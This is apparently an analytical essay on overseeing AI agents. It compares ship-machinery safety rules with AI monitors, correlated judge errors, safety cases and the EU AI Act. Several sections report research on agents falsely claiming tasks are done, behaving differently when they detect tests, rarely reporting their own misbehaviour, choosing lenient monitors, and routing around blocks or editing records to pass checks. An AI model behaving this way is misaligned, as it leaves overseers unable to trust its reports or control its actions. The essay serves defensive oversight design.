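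What happens after the stop also matters. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a ship's machinery to be reset by hand after an automatic safety trip. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent look for another route after a block, which is reasonable for programming, where most blocks are probably false alarms. For payments, requiring a manual reset seems better, since an agent that keeps trying will eventually find a route the monitor misses.

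A company can have more time to respond to an AI agent's mistake than a crew has when an engine room floods. The company can hold the agent's emails for ten minutes or a payment until the afternoon, but nobody can slow the water entering an engine room. Delaying every action would remove the speed that made the agent worth using, so it makes sense to delay only actions the company can't undo.

Trials also go faster, because an agent that edits 2,000 files a day will produce any common error many times in a month, whereas the imaginary ship had ten faults a year. Somebody still has to find the errors, and can't rely on the agent's own reports to do so. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that reported tasks as finished when the state of the system showed they weren't. A company therefore has to check whether the file changed or the bank recorded the payment.

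Freezing the logic is harder than it looks. A company can stay on one version of a model, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that such systems behave differently with different prompts, and that their risks change with further training and with where people use them. In practice the instructions are part of the logic, so a company that keeps the same model but lets any employee rewrite its instructions hasn't frozen much. It can rerun a stored set of test cases after every change, which takes hours instead of six months but covers only the cases in the set. A company that refuses all updates may also miss a safer version.

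Bringing back the staff works only if they still know the job. Ships must have manual controls that a crew can use for prolonged periods, and a company that has dismissed its accounts clerks may have no equivalent. If Bainbridge was right that skills fade without practice, the people named in the plan also need to do some of the work by hand occasionally.

### The case for fewer human checks

Having people routinely approve an AI system's actions achieves very little. Claude Code's users approved almost every request, and Anthropic's paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier. A person clicking "approve" also sees only a line of text, whereas an engineer on watch walked round the machinery.

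The volume of actions makes careful approval impractical anyway. If a company's agents took 50,000 actions a day, reading them all at 30 seconds each would take about 417 hours. That would occupy about 52 people working eight-hour days, at a task similar to Mackworth's Clock Test.

The same staff could stop more harmful actions by reviewing fewer cases. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful and the monitor had the rates that Anthropic measured on real actions, 17% misses and 0.4% false alarms, it would hold about 48 actions, of which about 8 would be harmful. One person could review them in 16 hours, at 20 minutes each. If that person wrongly released a fifth of the harmful ones, the company would still stop between six and seven. If staff instead reviewed all 10,000 actions at 20 seconds each, they would need 56 hours and, at the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, would stop between one and two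 harmful actions.

The Swedish breast-screening trial is a precedent for concentrating people on the riskiest cases, but a person still read every scan in that trial, whereas the proposal for agents would leave some cases without human review.

The objections that matter here concern harm that the monitor misses and a person would have caught, and harm that no trial would have revealed. A list of the monitor's faults is not enough, because human watchkeepers have faults too.

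### Faults nobody listed

Failure analysis works on a ship because an oil pump can fail in a limited number of ways. An AI agent with access to a company's files, email and bank account can do damage in ways no analyst would think of. Even for healthcare alone, *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) acknowledges that developers haven't yet fully listed what they need to monitor and that the list will grow. It expects that very high-risk uses will still need human oversight.

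A monitor's good result on one kind of fault is also weak evidence that it will catch another. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that AI monitors' performance varied substantially with the type of task. For example, they often missed flattery and biased reasoning, though they raised few false alarms about either.

One reply is to list what the agent may do instead of what could go wrong. If a payment must match an order, a delivery record and a known bank account, nobody has to list the possible frauds. This works well for payments but badly for emails, because nobody can list every acceptable email. Another reply comes from driverless cars, where researchers counted crashes without listing the situations that cause them. Counting works only when people notice the harm, as they do with a crash, and a subtly wrong figure in a contract may stay hidden for years.

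### Models that make the same mistakes

A monitor that runs on its own computer with its own permissions satisfies the ship rules on independence, but it can still miss the same things as another monitor. Several groups have measured how much the errors of language models overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same one a third of the time if they guessed at random. The models actually chose the same one about 60% of the time. Random guessing is a somewhat low baseline, since some wrong answers are tempting to anybody. But the overlap was larger between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models, even from different developers. This makes it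 harder for a company to find monitors that are both accurate and independent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models tend to make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. They found that a model acting as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it, even after allowing for accuracy. Part of the reason is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

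Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard formula for how many independent votes a panel is worth:

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main test, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could never raise that total above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

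Under Eckhardt and Lee's theory, this would happen because some questions are harder than others. Kohli tested a version of that explanation, measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that it accounted for only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy on the main test. This result is compatible with the theory, which is about difficulty for the models. It suggests that different questions are hard for models and for people, which is a reason to keep people involved. Human annotators also scored higher than the models on the measure of independence, at 4.0 to 5.8 votes. However, the "right" answers in these tests were the majority views of human annotators, so some of the models' shared errors may be a shared reading of ambiguous sentences.

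Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, looked at newer and stronger models. Three leading judges from different companies were each right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Those figures imply that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. A second monitor with that much overlap would catch only about 40% of the first one's misses, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

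The remedy was to mix strong and weak models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones raised the panel's value from 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But the weaker judges made more mistakes. On the main test, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone. On a second set of questions, the mixed panel did best. So independence is useful, but a company shouldn't maximise it without regard to accuracy.

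Using the agent's own model as the monitor is riskier still if it judges its work in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate their own code changes. In a fresh conversation, the ratings put a working change above a broken one 99% of the time. When the model wrote and rated the change in a single response, this fell to 89%. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve an unsafe change. The effect was much weaker on stored examples from other sources, so a developer who tests a monitor on such examples can easily overestimate its reliability. Developers can easily reduce the bias by showing the action to the same model in a new conversation, where it did much better.

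Another remedy is to give the monitors separate records. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that monitors checking payments failed together when they relied on the same record, and that separate records and a fixed program for comparing them reduced the problem. A company could use this remedy with one brand of model, although varying both the model and the records would be safer.

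Except for Khullar's and Zanolini's, these experiments used exam questions or choices between two answers, so their percentages don't transfer to an agent's dangerous commands. The experiments are good evidence against multiplying miss rates but weaker evidence for human approval, since Anthropic's testers caught so little of what the monitor missed.

### Agents that respond to being watched

An engine's oil pressure is the same whether or not anyone reads the gauge, but a language model may behave differently when it is being observed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence, including an experiment in which leading models were asked to distinguish records of tests from records of real use and did so much better than chance.

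It is less clear whether models' awareness of being tested changes what they do. In one of the studies reviewed, changing this awareness shifted models' safety-related behaviour, but in different directions for different models. In another, adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that training with rewards can amplify behaviour that depends on whether the model is under oversight.

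Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it recognised a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but treats those cases as a lower bound on how often they recognised one, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

A company also can't count on agents to report themselves. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour to a monitor. When reporting was optional, the models did it in about 16% of the cases that called for it. They never reported the most serious misbehaviour, even under more pressure to use the tool. They also tended to pick the monitor they perceived as least strict, so the company should choose the monitor.

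A trial provides weaker evidence if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose an agent passes 10,000 staged tests without misbehaving. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate. If the agent recognised nine in ten of the tests and behaved well in those because they were tests, only 1,000 tests were informative and the bound rises to 0.3%. If it recognised all of them, the trial provides no evidence about real use, and a longer trial wouldn't help.

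An AI agent may behave better when it detects a test. Ship inspectors face a mild form of this problem because the crew, unlike the engine, can prepare for a survey. The usual remedy is to inspect without warning. A company can similarly make its tests harder for the agent to recognize by building them from real work. It can also monitor every action in the same way, so that the agent can't detect when it is unwatched, and check the effects in systems the agent can't alter. The agent may still be able to tell a staged opportunity to do harm from a real one. Where the possible harm is severe, limiting what the agent can do is therefore safer than relying on its good record.

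### Writing the argument down

OpenAI plans to require safety cases for its monitoring. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

A safety case for letting an agent edit files without approval might rest on four claims:

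1. The company can restore any file the agent changes. The evidence is a series of restoration drills.
2. The monitor catches more harmful edits than employees did. The evidence is a test of both on the same cases.
3. The agent can't change the monitor or the backups. The evidence is a separate team's failure to make it do so.
4. Approvals can return within a day if the agent gets worse. The evidence is a rehearsal with named staff.

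This form is useful because a critic can challenge one claim without disputing the whole argument. If the third claim fails, so does the first, because an agent that can delete the backups can make its edits permanent.

*A Structured Approach* argues that traditional safety cases suit AI badly because they assume the system's behaviour won't change. It offers reusable templates that developers can update as the system changes. Templates should make gaps easier to spot, but a well-organised argument can still rest on poor evidence, and the company that writes it usually wants the system approved. On ships, a Coast Guard officer decides whether to give approval, and a safety case gives much less assurance if nobody outside the company can reject it.

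Under the ship rules, an owner who wants to substitute different equipment for what the rules require must compare a failure analysis of the standard arrangement with one of the substitute. AI companies could copy this by analysing how an agent's human approver fails as well as how the monitor does, though few seem likely to want to document the approver's failures.

### What European law requires

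The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach from the ship rules. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
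- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system in a safe state

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, and it sets no miss rate for the person or the machine. A company could probably satisfy it with a few well-equipped people who review flagged cases. But it has no equivalence clause like the one that lets a shipowner take people off watch by showing that the ship is as safe without them. The provider of a high-risk AI system must make human oversight possible even if a trial showed that it added nothing. The one strict staffing rule covers systems that identify people remotely by face or body. At least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

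The AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias looks weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty falls mainly on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Awareness may change little, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent the bias. An overseer who gets 400 requests an hour will approve most of them, even if they understand automation bias well.

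The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A company that has reason to think its system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty to suspend use resembles the Coast Guard's power to restore a crew, except that the company that would lose money by stopping makes the first decision.

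None of this applies yet. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The original deadline for the first group was 2 August 2026. Systems already in use on the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long for many of them, but it gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged.

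The EU AI Act covers AI agents without defining them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by function, whatever their architecture. The July amendment added "Agentic AI" to a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess systems, but did not define the term. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, draft guidelines from May 2026 would classify a system by its intended purpose and treat a group of linked agents as one system. A high-risk system would remain high-risk even if a person were involved.

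An agent that sorts job applications would therefore probably be high-risk, but one that edits documents and pays suppliers probably wouldn't be. Article 14 leaves the company to decide how closely to watch the second kind.

### One company agent, several watches

Suppose a company has an agent of that second kind, which may edit files, send messages and make payments. A single level of supervision would be too strict for the files or too loose for the payments. The company can start by asking when a human check before the action is worth its cost:

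chance of harm × chance the monitor misses it × chance the reviewer catches it × loss > cost of the check

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor misses a fifth of the harmful actions, the reviewer catches half of those misses, and each check costs $2 of the reviewer's time. A check pays for itself only if a harmful action would cost more than $20,000. That threshold rises to $200,000 if the reviewer catches just 5% of the monitor's misses, as Anthropic's testers did, and falls to about $11,000 if the reviewer looks at a separate record and catches 90%. The more of the monitor's misses a reviewer catches, the more actions are worth checking, so a careless check is rarely worth making.

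All these figures are invented, and the chance of harm will differ between actions. The loss depends on whether the company can undo the action in time. That leads to something like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Likely worst loss | Time to respond | Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file with saved versions | Yes | A few hours' work | Days, if somebody notices | Monitor alone, with occasional samples |
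| Delete a file | Only if a copy exists | Months of work | None without a copy | Agent may only move files to a 30-day holding folder |
| Message a colleague | Mostly, with a correction | Confusion | Hours | Monitor alone |
| Send customer data outside the company | No | A serious leak | None after sending | A person approves first |
| Pay a known supplier up to $10,000 | Sometimes | The payment | Until the bank releases it | Fixed rules and a monitor, with a two-hour hold |
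| Pay a new account or a larger sum | Rarely | The payment | Until the bank releases it | Two people check a separate record |

Changing the action an agent can take can replace a watch. If the agent can only move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, a mistake takes a few minutes to undo, and nobody has to approve each move. This takes less work than building a better monitor and doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

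The hold on small payments has to be long enough for the people available to stop one. If the monitor takes one minute to raise an alarm, a finance officer takes 45 minutes to respond and cancelling the bank instruction takes five, the total is 51 minutes, well within a two-hour hold. At three in the morning nobody is on duty, so the hold should run until the office opens. Unlike an engine short of oil, the agent can wait that long.

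For larger payments, the two people should check more than the invoice that the agent read. Zanolini notes that accountants have long checked payments against records outside the requester's control, such as the supplier list, the order and the delivery note. In his tests, a rule that required approval from monitors reading at least two different sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that only counted votes blocked 7.4% and was no safer.

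The rows of the table depend on each other. If the supplier list is an ordinary file, the agent can edit it under the loosest watch and then make a payment that matches it. The company has to keep that list, the payment limits and the monitor's settings where the agent can't change them. It also needs a daily total, because 20 payments of $9,900 are each within the limit for single payments but add up to $198,000.

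When the model's supplier releases a new version, small payments could go back to human approval while the company tests it. If the monitor caught all 300 of 300 realistic planted errors, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate on errors of that kind below about 1%. Approving payments in the meantime would also give staff some of the practice they will need if the new version fails.
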